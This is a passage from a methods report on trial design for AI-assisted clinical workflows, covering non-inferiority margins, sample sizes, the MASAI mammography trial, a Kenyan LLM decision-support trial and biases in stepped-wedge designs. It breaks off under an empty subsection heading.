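Let *d* be the rate of missed cancers under the adaptive workflow minus the rate under the static baseline, and let δ be the non-inferiority margin. In a superiority trial, investigators start by assuming that *d* is zero and look for evidence of a difference. In a non-inferiority trial, they start by assuming that the adaptive workflow is worse by δ or more, and they need enough data to reject that assumption. Patrick Phillips, in a talk for the Society for Clinical Trials, describes this change as conceptual, not just numerical.

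The workflow should pass both tests before a hospital adopts it. Because both are required, neither test needs a stricter significance level, but the chance of passing both is lower than the chance of passing either one alone.

If the investigators count only readings, the result of the workload test is largely known in advance, because the allocation rule fixes most of the count. Radiologists' hours are more informative. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) assumed in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour. At that speed, the invented service saves 1,200 hours a year. If the workflow also recalled 500 more women and each took a radiologist one hour, over 40% of the saving would be lost.

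### Setting and defending the margin

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the choice of the non-inferiority margin*, written for drug trials, specifies a two-sided 95% confidence interval for this test. It requires investigators to justify the margin on both clinical and statistical grounds and gives no single margin for all trials. The agency intends to replace it with the *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials*. Consultation on the 2025 draft ended in May 2026.

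A margin should be smaller than the benefit of whatever the new arrangement removes. In the invented service, two radiologists without AI find 500 cancers and one finds 450, so the second reader adds 0.5 cancers per 1,000 scans. The margin used so far is also 0.5, so a workflow that removed the second reader without replacing them would fall exactly on the limit. Real services have the same problem, since Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 than single reading. Drug trials commonly set the margin to preserve at least half of the existing treatment's benefit, which would give a margin of 0.25 in the invented service.

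The investigators must also weigh the margin against the saving. A loss of 0.5 per 1,000 means 50 missed cancers for 60,000 readings saved, or one missed cancer for every 24 hours of radiologists' time saved. A loss of 0.25 per 1,000 means one for every 48 hours. Patients and managers can debate these figures much more easily than δ.

Margins can be absolute or relative. An absolute margin becomes too generous if the outcome turns out to be rarer than expected. For example, if the static baseline misses only 0.5 cancers per 1,000, a margin of 0.5 per 1,000 lets the number of misses double. A relative margin shrinks with the baseline rate, so the trial may end up too small. Investigators also can't safely borrow a margin from another trial. *Annual versus less frequent mammographic surveillance*, a British trial in women who had had surgery for breast cancer, needed only 5,000 women because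 its margin was 3 percentage points of breast cancer survival. In the invented service, 3 percentage points would be 3,000 women a year, five times the number who have cancer.

Small losses can also accumulate. If a workflow passes its trial despite losing 0.2 per 1,000 and becomes the new baseline, the next version can lose another 0.2 and still pass. Later trials should therefore measure the total loss against the original double reading.

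### A sample-size calculation for missed cancers

Suppose that the outcome is a cancer that screening missed and that doctors diagnose within two years. The static baseline misses 100 of the 600 cancers in 100,000 scans, and for simplicity all of them come to light in that time, so the rate *p* is 0.001. If the two workflows are equally safe, the number of women needed in each arm is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / δ².

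The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence interval. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing if the workflows really are equally safe. With δ = 0.0005, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.002 / 0.00000025, or about 63,000 women per arm.

| Margin, in extra missed cancers per 1,000 | Women per arm, 80% power | Women per arm, 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63,000 | 84,000 |
| 0.25 | 251,000 | 336,000 |

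Halving the margin quadruples the sample size because δ is squared in the formula. The hypothetical service could recruit enough patients for the looser margin in about 15 months, but would need five years for the stricter one at 80% power, so several hospitals would have to take part. If the trial randomised clinic days or clinicians, the investigators would also have to multiply these sample sizes by the design effect.

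The required sample size depends heavily on the assumption that the workflows are equally safe and on the choice of comparator. In the example used earlier to separate the effects of AI advice and allocation, the adaptive workflow finds 525 cancers, usual practice without AI finds 500, and two radiologists with the same AI advice find 530. With the stricter margin of 0.25, a trial against usual practice needs about 55,000 women per arm, while a trial against two radiologists with AI needs about 284,000. The first trial is smaller because the AI advice more than makes up for the cancers missed by removing a reader. Investigators therefore have a strong practical reason to choose usual practice as the comparator, even though that comparison is less informative about the effect of allocation.

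### MASAI

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) is the completed randomised trial closest to this report's question. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the investigators randomised 105,934 women at four Swedish screening sites. Software assigned each woman to an arm after her mammogram, so neither she nor the radiographer could influence the assignment. Only 172 of the women who came for screening opted out.

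In the control arm, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the AI arm, Transpara 1.7.0 scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, about 92% of the total, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw every score, and for scores of 8 to 10 they could also display marks on suspicious areas after a first look without them. They were instructed to recall women in the highest-scoring 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

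The same 16 radiologists read scans for both arms, but in separate sessions. Before each session, the radiologist rolled a die to decide which arm to read. The separate sessions kept the two mixtures of scans apart, although habits formed in one arm could still carry over to the other.

The primary outcome was interval cancers, and the margin allowed at most 20% more of them in the AI arm. Lång and colleagues say only that they set this figure by considering the interplay of workload and interval cancers, which is a weak justification for such an important choice. At the control arm's eventual rate, a 20% increase would be 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women.

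*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) had reported detection, recall and workload.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI | Comparison (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
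| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 | Ratio 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 | Ratio 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | *p* = 0.031 |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | *p* = 0.88 |
| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% | Ratio 1.08 (0.99 to 1.17) |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44.2% fewer |

Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists did not recall.

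#### A narrow pass

The upper end of the confidence interval for interval cancers was 1.18, just below the limit of 1.20, so the AI arm was non-inferior. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports 82 interval cancers in the AI arm and 93 in the control arm. Two more in the AI arm would have raised the upper end to about 1.21, and the trial would not have shown non-inferiority.

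Lång and colleagues expected 100,000 women to give at least 80% power. But with about 93 interval cancers in each arm, the trial would have had only about a one in four chance of showing non-inferiority if AI triage had been exactly as safe as double reading. To reach 80% power at that rate, AI triage would have had to reduce interval cancers by more than a fifth. The trial showed non-inferiority because the AI arm had fewer interval cancers than the control arm.

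The result does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The ecancer article says that AI cut them by 12%, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The article's headline claim of fewer aggressive and advanced cancers is uncertain for the same reason. The largest of these differences was in the more aggressive subtypes, with 43 cases against 59, and even there the confidence interval for the ratio is about 0.49 to 1.08. Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive.

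#### The bundle and the triage rule

MASAI is evidence that the bundle of AI scores, marks, recall instruction and triage, as a whole, is non-inferior to double reading without AI on interval cancers, with 44% fewer readings. This is strong evidence for replacing double reading with the bundle in a Swedish screening service with similar equipment and experienced radiologists.

The trial does not show that triage is better than, or even no worse than, a fixed level of review with the same AI. It had no group in which two radiologists read every scan with the AI's scores and marks, so the extra detections could have come entirely from the AI's help with reading rather than from triage. Lång and colleagues also expected the scores to make radiologists less inclined to recall women with low scores and more alert to cancer in women with high ones. A hospital could get that effect while still having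 two radiologists read every scan.

Studies without triage found similar benefits. Hernström and colleagues compare their result with a Spanish study of 11,998 women in which two radiologists used AI on every scan. On mammograms, cancer detection was 8.1 per 1,000 women, against 5.7 in a matched group from earlier years, an increase similar to MASAI's at the same ages. The historical control makes this weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* includes the Korean AI-STREAM study, in which a single radiologist read each scan and AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. The review pools MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM but advises against using the pooled figure, because the three studies were designed to answer different questions.

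MASAI had no silent scoring in the control arm, but the investigators could add it by running the original software on the stored images, which Lång and colleagues planned to keep for reanalysis with updated algorithms. The most useful comparison would be between women in the two arms with scores of 1 to 7, who made up about three-quarters of the AI arm. Radiologists saw no AI marks for these women, so the AI arm differed from the control arm mainly in having one reader instead of two and in showing that reader the score.

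### When better decisions do not change patient outcomes

In MASAI, screening found 76 more cancers in the AI arm, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared over the next two years. Randomisation should have given the arms similar numbers of cancers, so, chance aside, most of the other 65 were probably tumours that would have surfaced later, and some might never have caused symptoms. Finding a harmless tumour raises sensitivity without helping the woman. The types of cancer are fairly reassuring, since 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive and low-grade in situ cancers, the type most likely to be harmless, did not increase. Interval cancers are still closer to patient outcomes than detection is, because detection measures the screening process.

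*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a Kenyan trial that found a wider gap. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. Clinical officers train for three years and provide much of Kenya's primary care. In the intervention arm, a tool built on the language model GPT-4o read the officer's notes during the visit and displayed advice with a green, yellow or red alert. The officers made every decision in both arms, so the trial tested AI advice rather than adaptive allocation.

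Family physicians reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or having a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

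The officers did not always act on good advice. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the physicians judged the officer's response unjustified in 716. Officers could also copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so some of the better ratings may reflect better notes rather than better care. Rates of correct antibiotic prescribing and of starting treatment for high blood pressure did not clearly change.

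Even a meaningful improvement in reasoning may change outcomes only slightly because many conditions in primary care are self-limiting, says the investigator Alastair Denniston in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Suppose a tool corrects the treatment plan for 5% of patients, and the wrong plan would have caused treatment to fail in one in ten of them. The failure rate then falls by 0.5 percentage points, from 2.0% to 1.5%. A trial would need about 16,000 patients per arm to detect this, given the design effect of 1.5 that Agweyu and colleagues assumed. They had planned to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, and had less than a third as many patients per arm.

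The raw percentages could also mislead, because each clinic's patients were unevenly divided between the arms. One clinic supplied 585 control patients and 90 intervention patients, and another supplied 401 and 1,088. If failure rates differ between clinics, the raw comparison partly reflects those differences. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool. Randomising officers separately within each clinic, and balancing how many patients they usually see, would have reduced the imbalance.

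The adjusted analysis put the effect at 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients (range 13 fewer to 1 more). This would satisfy a margin of 2 extra failures per 1,000, but the investigators had not set a margin, and choosing one after seeing the results proves little. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their summary, but their warning that the lack of a difference is not evidence of equivalent safety is more accurate.

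A trial of adaptive allocation should therefore judge safety by patient outcomes and use process measures to explain the result. If missed cancers do not fall, records of what the AI advised, what the radiologist decided and whether the woman attended further tests can show where the benefit was lost.

### Errors that move from one group of patients to another

An adaptive workflow gives some patients less human attention and may give others more. Its errors can therefore fall on different people even if its overall result stays the same. The table gives another invented result for 100,000 women in each arm and divides the same missed cancers in two ways.

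| Group | Cancers present in each arm | Missed, static baseline | Missed, adaptive workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-review cases | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| High-review cases | 540 | 90 | 70 |
| Women under 50 | 120 | 20 | 38 |
| Women aged 50 and over | 480 | 80 | 62 |
| All women | 600 | 100 | 100 |

The overall difference in missed cancers is zero, with a confidence interval from about 28 fewer to 28 more. This is within the margin of 0.5 per 1,000, or 50 cancers, so the workflow passes. But it misses half of the cancers among the low-review cases, compared with one in six under double reading, and nearly doubles the misses among women under 50.

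Accepting the exchange because the total has not changed would be a mistake if the gain among high-review cases comes from the AI's marks, because the hospital could keep the marks and restore the second reader for at least some low-review cases. The exchange would also be hard to justify to younger women, who would be worse off for the sake of the saving.

Investigators can detect such shifts if they plan these analyses before the trial:

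- A comparison of missed cancers among the low-review cases of both arms, with a separate margin. This requires silent scoring. In the example it gives 20 extra misses, with an interval from about 8 to 32.
- A test of whether the workflow's effect differs between groups (an interaction test).
- The share of each group that the rule sends to reduced review. If it sends 80% of younger women there and 50% of older women, younger women bear more of the risk even if the rule is equally accurate for both.
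- Recalls and false alarms by group, because extra errors of this kind also harm patients.

In MASAI, false positives were almost equal overall, with 772 in the AI arm and 765 in the control arm, but Hernström and colleagues report a higher false-positive rate with AI from age 60. Screening in the AI arm also found fewer invasive lobular cancers (31, compared with 40 in the control arm), a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram. The interval for the ratio between the arms, 0.48 to 1.23, is wide enough for chance to explain the difference. The Spanish study also found fewer lobular cancers with AI, again in small numbers, so later trials should name this comparison in advance. Gommers and colleagues, however, found that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across age and breast density.

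The list of groups has to be short. If investigators test ten groups separately at the 5% level and the workflow affects none of them, the chance of at least one false finding is about 40%. In small groups, a test can fail to detect real harm. If only 5 missed cancers are expected in a group, the number could double to 10 without the difference being statistically significant. For such groups, investigators should report the confidence interval.

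## How stepped-wedge trials work and where they mislead

A health service that has decided to bring the adaptive workflow to all its hospitals can rarely install it everywhere on the same day. If it randomises the order in which hospitals start, the roll-out becomes a stepped-wedge trial. *Grand rounds in methodology* (Watson and Hooper, 2025) reports that the number of articles with "stepped-wedge" in the title rose from 25 in 2014 to 208 in 2024. But a stepped-wedge trial relies more heavily on its statistical model than a parallel-group trial does, and the usual model can estimate zero effect even when the benefit is real.

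### The schedule and the standard model

In this example, investigators randomly assign eight hospitals like the invented service to four sequences, with two hospitals in each. The trial has five three-month periods. The number after "adaptive" in the table is the exposure time in periods.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence 1 | Static | Adaptive, 1 | Adaptive, 2 | Adaptive, 3 | Adaptive, 4 |
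| Sequence 2 | Static | Static | Adaptive, 1 | Adaptive, 2 | Adaptive, 3 |
| Sequence 3 | Static | Static | Static | Adaptive, 1 | Adaptive, 2 |
| Sequence 4 | Static | Static | Static | Static | Adaptive, 1 |
| Share of hospitals that have switched | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |

The schedule allows two kinds of comparison. Analysts can compare a hospital with itself before and after its switch, and they can compare hospitals that have switched with hospitals that have not, within the same period. The standard model, which Hussey and Hughes introduced in 2007, combines the two. It describes the average outcome *Y* at site *s* in period *t* as

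*Y*ₛₜ = μₜ + αₛ + θ*D*ₛₜ + εₛₜ.

- μₜ is the period effect, the level that all sites share in period *t*. It reflects seasons, new scanners and an ageing population.
- αₛ is the site effect, a lasting difference between site *s* and the others, for instance because it serves older women.
- θ is the treatment effect. *D*ₛₜ is 1 if the site has switched by period *t* and 0 if it has not, so θ counts only after the switch.
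- εₛₜ is the error, the chance variation that remains.

The period effect, μₜ, is essential because more hospitals have switched by the later periods. In the table, the adaptive results come from period 4 on average and the static results from period 2. If better scanners raise cancer detection by 0.1 per 1,000 each period and the workflow has no effect, comparing all adaptive results with all static ones shows a false gain of 0.2 per 1,000. Including μₜ removes this error if the scanners improve at the same rate in every hospital.

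### How a real gain can produce an estimate of zero

The model has only one θ, so it assumes that the effect is constant from the first period after the switch. This assumption fails if radiologists need months to learn the new way of working.

The smallest example has two sites and three periods. Site A switches in period 2 and site B in period 3. Without the new workflow, the outcome would always be 10. The workflow adds θ₁ = 2 in a site's first period of exposure and θ₂ = 6 in its second, an average gain of 4. Subtracting one site's outcome from the other's in each period removes the period effects and leaves the lasting difference between the sites, *a*, plus any difference due to the workflow.

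| Period | Site A | Site B | A − B | A − B in symbols | A − B under the constant-effect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | *a* | *a* |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 2 | *a* + θ₁ | *a* + θ |
| 3 | 16 | 12 | 4 | *a* + θ₂ − θ₁ | *a* |

Under the constant-effect model, the sites should differ by *a* both in period 1, when neither has switched, and in period 3, when both have. The least-squares estimate of *a* is therefore the average of those two differences, and the estimate of θ is the difference in period 2 minus that average:

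(*a* + θ₁) − ½[*a* + (*a* + θ₂ − θ₁)] = 1.5θ₁ − 0.5θ₂.

With gains of 2 and 6, the estimate is 3 − 3 = 0. Site A is ahead in period 3 because its staff have had longer to learn, but the model counts half of that lead as a permanent site advantage and subtracts it from the effect. If the second gain were 8, the estimate would be −1 and a helpful workflow would look harmful. If the benefit faded from 6 to 2, the estimate would be 8, which is more than either site gained in any period.

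Adding sites does not solve the problem. Halkiewicz and Alexeev (2026), in *Adequacy radii for stepped-wedge trials with time-varying effects*, prove that the weights stay at 1.5 and −0.5 regardless of how many sites follow each of the two sequences. They also give a formula for longer schedules. With four sequences and five periods, the weights on the effects in the first to fourth periods of exposure are 1.0, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2, respectively.

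These weights are especially dangerous if an adaptive workflow does harm that grows. Suppose radiologists slowly come to rely on the AI too much, so that the workflow misses an extra 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 cancers per 1,000 in successive periods of exposure. The average loss is 0.25, which would reach the stricter non-inferiority margin discussed earlier. The model estimates a loss of only 0.05, so the workflow would wrongly pass in a large enough trial. Halkiewicz and Alexeev show that whenever the effect changes by the same amount each period, this analysis estimates the effect half a period after the switch, even if the trial lasts for years.

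The weights above apply when analysts estimate each site effect separately (fixed effects). Many instead assume site effects follow a common distribution (random effects), which gives more influence to comparisons between sites in the same period and reduces the bias. The reduction is slight when sites are large. In one of Halkiewicz and Alexeev's examples, the effect rises steadily from half to one and a half times its average over four periods. The fixed-effects estimate is too low by 67% of the average and the random-effects estimate by 62%. That example corresponds to about 200 patients per site and period with an intracluster correlation of 0.01. A breast screening centre sees far more patients than that.

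### Models that let the effect change with exposure

The remedy is to replace θ with a separate effect for each exposure time and report the average of these effects. In the two-site example, the difference between the sites changes by 2 from period 1 to period 2, so the effect in the first period of exposure is 2. In period 3, site A is 4 ahead of site B, and site B is 2 ahead of where it would have been without exposure, so the effect in site A's second period of exposure is 6. The average of the two effects is 4, which is correct.

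This calculation assumes that site B gained as much in its first period of exposure as site A did in its own, earlier one. If site B had received better software or learned from site A's mistakes, the answer would be wrong, and the data could not reveal the error because no site is left under the old arrangement in period 3. *Optimizing precision in stepped-wedge designs via machine learning and quadratic inference functions* (Lyu and Wang, 2026) lists four possible assumptions: the effect is constant, varies with exposure time, varies with calendar time, or varies with both. Under the last two, analysts cannot estimate the effect in a trial's final period if every site has switched by then.

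The exposure-time model also gives less precise estimates. Halkiewicz and Alexeev cite Kenny and colleagues, who found that keeping 90% power commonly requires 1.5 to 3 times the sample size, and often more. In Halkiewicz and Alexeev's own example, with 24 sites and five periods, the estimate's variance is 2.27 times as large as under the constant-effect model.

#### How much variation the simple model can tolerate

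Investigators may want to keep the simpler model when the effect changes only a little, and Halkiewicz and Alexeev calculate how much change is acceptable. Their "adequacy radius" is the largest variation in the effect at which the usual 95% confidence interval still contains the true average effect at least 90% of the time. They measure variation as the root-mean-square distance of the effects from their average, divided by the effect that the trial has 80% power to detect.

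For a balanced stepped-wedge trial with fixed site effects and at least four periods, the radius is always about 0.12. If the trial aims to detect 1 extra cancer per 1,000, a benefit that grew steadily from about 0.84 to 1.16 per 1,000 over four periods would nearly reach the radius. Few new ways of working are that stable. When 12 hospital wards in one trial stopped weekend therapy services one after another, the estimated variation was about five times the radius.

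Investigators should choose the exposure-time model in the protocol, unless they have strong reasons to expect an immediate and stable effect. Testing first for whether the effect varies with exposure time, and then choosing a model, is unsafe because the test can miss substantial variation. Halkiewicz and Alexeev re-analysed a trial of digital support for tuberculosis treatment in 18 facilities and found no significant variation, but the test had only a 37% chance of detecting variation large enough to halve the coverage of the confidence interval.

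Keeping some sites under the old arrangement until the trial ends reduces the variance that choice adds, because every period then has a control group. With 4 of the 24 sites kept back in this way, the best schedule reduces the variance from 2.27 to 1.52 times that of the simple analysis, and with 8 it falls to 1.29. The calculations use particular correlations and assume the same effect at every site, so these figures can guide planning but won't hold for every trial.

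#### Machine-learning adjustment

Lyu and Wang try to recover precision by accounting for differences between patients that affect outcomes regardless of the workflow. Older women, for example, have more cancers. They train a machine-learning model to predict each person's outcome from characteristics recorded at the start, then estimate the workflow's effect from the variation the predictions leave unexplained. The model is trained on one group of sites and applied to another, so it never predicts outcomes it was trained on. A second component learns from the data how to weight correlated outcomes from the same site or person.

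Lyu and Wang prove that, in large samples, this weighting is never less precise than treating the outcomes as independent. They recommend ordinary regression when each part of the data has fewer than about 50 observations, and machine learning for trials like that of a Chicago police training programme, which randomised 5,537 officers to 72 starting months. A trial with four or nine sites is far from those conditions. Adjustment also cannot replace the missing control group in the last period.

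### Who enters the trial after a site has switched

In many stepped-wedge trials, staff recruit patients throughout the trial and know which arrangement their hospital is using. They may, deliberately or not, enrol different kinds of patients before and after the switch. If doctors who trust a new system enrol sicker patients once they have it, the system will look worse than it is.

Yakimova, Wiggins and colleagues (2025) assessed this risk in 64 stepped-wedge trials published in 2023. In *Role of recruitment bias in stepped-wedge cluster randomised controlled trials*, they judged 35 trials (55%) to be at high risk of recruitment bias, 20 (31%) to raise some concerns and 9 (14%) to be at low risk. Their definition also includes faults in the randomisation itself, which they found in 15 trials. In 21 trials, staff who knew the allocation recruited patients after randomisation.

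These figures measure how well the trials guarded against bias and reported their safeguards, not how biased their results were. The reviewers recorded some concerns whenever a report called the allocation random without explaining the method. They used a checklist written for cluster trials in general because none exists for stepped-wedge trials. They consider the risk of bias comparable to that in other cluster trials.

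The best protection is to remove any choice about who enters the trial. Investigators can recruit everyone before they randomise the sites, or take all eligible cases from routine records, which usually requires an ethics committee to waive individual consent. Even then, staff may influence where patients go. A doctor who distrusts single reading might refer a high-risk woman to a neighbouring hospital that has not yet switched, so analysts should check whether the number and type of patients change at each step.

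### Few sites, late switches and coinciding changes

Four hospitals switching over four steps can do so in only 24 orders. A randomisation test measures how unusual the result is among all the orders the draw could have produced, so its p-value can never be below 1/24, or about 4.2%. Model-based tests can give smaller values, but with so few sites they estimate the variation between sites poorly and often overstate the evidence unless analysts apply a small-sample correction. Such a correction does not help if one of the four hospitals is unusual and happens to switch first.

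#### Late switching

Sites often switch late because the software does not connect to their records or staff have not finished training. Trialists usually analyse each site by its planned date, which preserves the randomisation but dilutes the effect. In a stepped-wedge trial the dilution can be extreme. If every hospital in the four-sequence schedule switched one period late, the effect in the first planned period of exposure would be zero. The weights on the other three periods (0.3, −0.1 and −0.2) add up to zero, so the constant-effect model with fixed site effects would estimate no effect, however good the workflow was.

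Using the dates when hospitals actually switched avoids the dilution but loses the protection of randomisation, because the hospitals that switch late may be those with the worst staff shortages. A better solution is to build into every sequence an implementation period long enough for a slow site to finish, and to exclude its results from the main analysis.

#### Software updates and staff changes

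The period effect adjusts for events that affect all sites equally, such as a flu season, but not for events that affect a single site. If a hospital hires two experienced radiologists in the week it switches workflows, the estimated effect of the workflow will include theirs. One such coincidence matters little among 19 hospitals but could decide the result among four.

A software update creates the opposite problem, because the period effect can hide the update's effect. In the two-site example, suppose the software adds 2 regardless of length of exposure, until an update in period 3 raises the gain to 5 at both sites. The outcomes are 10, 12 and 15 at site A and 10, 10 and 15 at site B, so the differences are 0, 2 and 0. The constant-effect and exposure-time models both estimate a gain of 2. The period effect absorbs the other 3, because by then no site is left without the software for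 comparison. Investigators should therefore freeze the software or, if they cannot, schedule updates for the middle of the roll-out, when several sites are in each condition.

Changes to the surrounding procedures can matter as much as changes to the AI. Afshar, Resnik and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, describe how the University of Wisconsin introduced software that records conversations between clinicians and patients and drafts the clinical note. Before the trial, 20 clinicians used it for about three months. The hospital had simplified the template for notes, which removed the automatic list of diagnoses, and the accuracy of diagnosis coding fell from 79% to 35%. A new template and more training raised it to 80%. If this had happened during the trial, the analysts could have attributed the drop to the AI instead of the template.

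The team also built a monitoring system that compared recent changes among clinicians with and without the software. For the weeks around the template problem, it estimated that clinicians spent 0.43 more hours a day on notes, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.91. Its estimates for the other two measures were even less certain. People found the coding problem by checking 797 visits by hand, which suggests that automated monitoring of a small group is a poor substitute for looking at the records.

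### Better staggered designs, and when not to stagger

Watson and Hooper accept that roll-outs are often gradual but argue that investigators need not use the classic schedule. The most informative results come from the periods just before and after each site's switch, and from periods in which some sites have switched and others have not. Implementation periods remove these results. Watson and Hooper calculated the power of several designs with six sequences, one site per sequence and 20 patients per site in each period, assuming an effect of 0.35 standard deviations.

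| Design | Power, intracluster correlation 0.05 | Power, intracluster correlation 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Classic stepped wedge | 80% | 91% |
| With implementation periods | 66% | 78% |
| With long implementation periods | 49% | 60% |
| Hybrid with implementation periods | 79% | 93% |
| The same hybrid without its first and last periods | 68% | 86% |
| Staircase, one period before and one after the switch | 59% | 67% |
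| Staircase, several periods before and after the switch | 70% | 86% |

In the **hybrid**, the first sequence uses the new arrangement from the start, the last gets it only after the trial ends, and the others switch at staggered times. This design recovers nearly all the power lost to the implementation periods. It also keeps a control group in every period, which Halkiewicz and Alexeev recommend for dealing with effects that change. A hospital adopting an adaptive workflow is likely to face both lost power and changing effects, so the hybrid is usually a better starting point than the classic schedule.

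A **staircase** design collects data at each site only just before and after it switches workflows. It has less power than a full stepped-wedge design but needs far fewer observations, which saves a lot of work when researchers must interview patients or review images specially for the trial. It suits effects that appear immediately. If radiologists take a year to adjust, data collection will have ended before the lasting effect appears.

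In a **batched** design, investigators randomise groups of sites as they become ready, and each group follows its own small stepped-wedge or staircase schedule. An international trial of training for bowel surgeons randomised a batch about every two months, provided at least 18 surgical units were ready. The trial could continue despite interruptions by the COVID-19 pandemic. The analysis must adjust for batch, because hospitals that are ready early may differ from the rest.

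A parallel cluster trial with a baseline period is often better than any of these. Half of the sites switch together after the baseline, and the other half wait until the trial ends. Halkiewicz and Alexeev confirm Lee and Cheung's earlier result that, in this design, the constant-effect estimate equals the average effect over exposure time, however the effect changes over that time. The bias described above therefore does not arise. In the 24-site example, the estimate's variance is 1.46 times that of the simple analysis of a classic stepped wedge, compared with 2.27 times for the exposure-time analysis of the same wedge.

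The parallel design is better if half of the sites can start at about the same time, if the effect is likely to grow or fade, or if the long-term effect matters most. In the classic stepped wedge, the longest exposure occurs only in the last period, when no control group remains, so the design provides the weakest evidence about whether a workflow remains safe after a year. A stepped wedge is better if a small technical team can install the system at only one or two sites at a time, or if the aim is to measure the initial effect of switching.

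Many investigators choose a stepped wedge because it guarantees the intervention to every site and so encourages sites to join. Watson and Hooper consider this argument moot, because a parallel trial can offer the intervention to its control sites at the end. (The ethical version of the argument is a separate question.)

### Four trials of AI and automated alerts

LuAna, a Brazilian trial, tests software that helps general practitioners read chest X-rays. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* (da Silva, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) gives its protocol. VITAL-MD tests DeepCARS, a system that predicts cardiac arrest on Korean hospital wards (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*). DETECT-IVE tests an alert for patients who may be progressing to brain death, whom German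 hospitals often fail to identify as possible organ donors. The alert uses a fixed rule (coma and no pupil reflexes), not machine learning (Schoene, Roessler and colleagues, 2025, *Automated screening for clinically ascertained loss of cerebral functions*). The fourth trial, in Wisconsin, tested note-writing software and followed the preparatory phase described above.

| | LuAna | VITAL-MD | DETECT-IVE | Wisconsin |
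|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units randomised | 9 cities, in 3 batches | 4 hospitals | 19 hospitals | 66 clinicians |
| Schedule | 10 monthly periods | 4 steps over 12 months | One hospital at a time over 30 months | 3 waves over 24 weeks |
| Primary outcome | Doctor correctly identifies an abnormality on the X-ray | Cardiac arrest among high-risk ward patients | Detection of brain death | Clinicians' self-reported well-being |
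| Change the trial was powered for | 67% to 77% | 6.7% to 4.0% | 6.9% to 10.9% | 90% power, based on past staff surveys |
| Results | Expected January 2027 | Expected 2027 | None yet; data collection ends around August 2027 | Published |

#### What the outcomes can show

After a site in the LuAna trial switches, its doctors first read each X-ray without help and decide how to manage the patient. They then see the AI's output and record whether they would change their reading. The trial can therefore show that AI improves what doctors write down, but not that patients get better treatment. Comparing the unaided readings with readings from before the switch will also show whether working with the AI changes how doctors read without it.

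VITAL-MD measures an outcome that matters directly to patients, but its investigators assume that DeepCARS will reduce cardiac arrests by 40%, based on earlier studies that include a non-randomised trial in which hospital deaths fell by 35%. The trial could easily miss a reduction of 15% or 20%, which would still be worthwhile.

The effect planned for in DETECT-IVE may also be too large. Schoene and colleagues planned for a rise of four percentage points in the share of patients whose brain death doctors detect. They cite an analysis of one German state in which doctors had failed to start a warranted evaluation in 3.4% of 7,389 cases. If the trial's hospitals miss a similar share, even a perfect alert could not produce the planned rise. However, missed cases at one hospital fell from 8.5% to 0.7% after it introduced the system, so some hospitals may have more room to improve.

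#### Hidden scores and high-risk patients

Only VITAL-MD's protocol describes silent scoring in the control condition. DeepCARS calculates a risk score for every patient from four vital signs, but only a research coordinator can see the scores before a hospital switches to the intervention. The main analysis covers patients whose score crosses the alert threshold at least once, about a tenth of all admissions. This focuses the analysis on patients whose care the alerts can change.

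The comparison is more prone to bias than it would be for scans, because the trial arm can affect a ward patient's score. If nurses measure vital signs more often after the switch, more patients will cross the threshold, and the extra ones will probably be less ill. The rate of cardiac arrest among high-risk patients would then fall even if the system prevented none. Kim and colleagues also plan an analysis of all ward patients, which avoids this problem and should carry considerable weight.

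DETECT-IVE also avoids selective recruitment, but does so by using records that German hospitals must by law send to the national organ procurement organisation. These records cover everyone with a brain injury who died in the participating hospitals.

#### Effects that change with exposure

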